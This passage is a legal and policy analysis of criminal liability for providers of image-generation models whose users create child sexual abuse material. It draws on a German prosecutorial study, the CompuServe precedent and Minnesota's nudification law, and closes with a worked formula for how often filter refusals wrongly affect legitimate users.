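The discussion so far has assumed that the company runs the generator on its own computers, where it can see requests and change the system. Some developers instead publish a model for anyone to download. A user can then run it at home, retrain it or remove its safeguards without the developer seeing any of this.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation under German criminal law. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the same hypothetical scenarios separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. In the starting scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately uses it to make illegal images. The developer had applied the best available safeguards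 before release and has no access to the model afterwards.

The user is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model could be an accomplice for supplying it, but only if they acted with intent, because carelessness is not enough for this crime. Intent here includes recognising that a crime may well follow and accepting that. Good safeguards make such acceptance hard to prove, so the developer in the starting scenario is unlikely to be guilty. Under German law only individuals can commit crimes, so a company's legal representative would face prosecution.

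The researchers then changed the scenario one factor at a time:

| Change | Effect on the person responsible for the model |
| --- | --- |
| Another party retrains the model and releases it | Liability moves mainly to the party that changed it last |
| The stated purpose includes nudity | This can help a prosecutor to prove intent |
| Safeguards are missing or outdated | This may show acceptance of the risk |
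| The terms of use forbid illegal images | No protection, and possibly evidence that the provider foresaw the risk |
| The provider runs the model as an online service | More knowledge of misuse, and a need to keep safeguards current |
| The service stores users' images | No liability without knowledge, but the provider must act quickly after learning of illegal ones |
| The provider knowingly sells data containing such images | The provider may be a main offender |

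The finding about terms of use mainly affects a provider that relies on a prohibition alone. Foreseeing a risk is only part of intent, and a provider that also has good safeguards has evidence that it did not accept the risk. The finding is therefore less unfair than it first looks, though it seems to leave a provider that forbids abuse worse off than one that ignores the subject.

Timing matters more for downloadable models than the table shows. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be up to date when the user gets access, which is at every request for an online service but at the time of download for a downloadable model, possibly years after publication. A researcher who puts a model in a permanent archive may be unable to update or withdraw it, and could fall below the standard without doing anything new. The developer therefore has control almost entirely before release,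 through steps such as cleaning the training data, testing the model, and giving a few people early access.

The researchers recommend that providers host their models where possible, since a host can update safeguards or shut the service down. A host also learns more about misuse, and that knowledge can create liability, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to publish the model and avoid learning how people use it. The researchers respond that people with technical expertise already know that some users will misuse an image generator. If courts agree, avoiding knowledge of specific misuse would be a poor defence.

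This is one group's reading of the law, and they knew of no pending prosecution of a provider. The nearest precedent is discouraging for both prosecutors and providers. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because users had reached illegal images through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year. The researchers say legislation did not give providers legal certainty until 2007.

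Hand's formula would not require every precaution before release, because it weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. A precaution prevents less harm if users can retrain the model to restore what the developer removed, though it may still stop the many users who lack the skill or patience to do so. A party that retrains a general model for sexual images and publishes the result has much less of an excuse, because it can foresee nearly every use.

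### The cost in refused requests

Critics of Minnesota's law think it bans too much. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), xAI says the law could cover satire, shirtless men and harmless swimwear, and offered a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers as an example. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Masnick objects that the law could apply to people editing photographs of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but opposed the final one, saying it failed to balance free speech with remedies for victims.

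The state answers that satire is exempt if nobody would take it for real, that an artist can still use Photoshop, and that a consenting adult who wants a nude picture can take one. These replies show that the lost uses have substitutes, but someone without the skill to use Photoshop still loses more than the state admits.

The size of the penalty affects how much a company will refuse. xAI calculated that, at $500,000 for each use, 100,000 images would cost it $50 billion. Because there is no defence for a company that took reasonable care, the safest policy is to refuse every borderline request. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok's features had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many legitimate edits the change prevented.

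The cost also depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a share $b$ of requests is abusive, a filter catches a share $t$ of those, and it wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the legitimate ones. The proportion of refusals that affect legitimate users is then

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + tb}$$

The share of a filter's refusals that are mistaken depends on how many requests are abusive. In an invented example, a filter catches 95% of abuse and wrongly refuses 2% of everything else. If 1% of requests are abusive, about 68% of its refusals are mistakes. If 30% are abusive, fewer than 5% are. If even half of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample lacked consent, about a third of Grok's public images were abusive. The usual worry about refusing innocent people was therefore at its weakest in January 2026. It becomes stronger as abusive users leave, so a company might reasonably relax a strict filter later.

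Some precautions require refusing few or no requests. X could have let people decide whether strangers may edit their photographs, or had Grok send its pictures privately to the user instead of posting them. A determined user with a saved copy of a photograph could have got around either measure, but each would have made it harder to humiliate someone in public while still letting people edit their own pictures.
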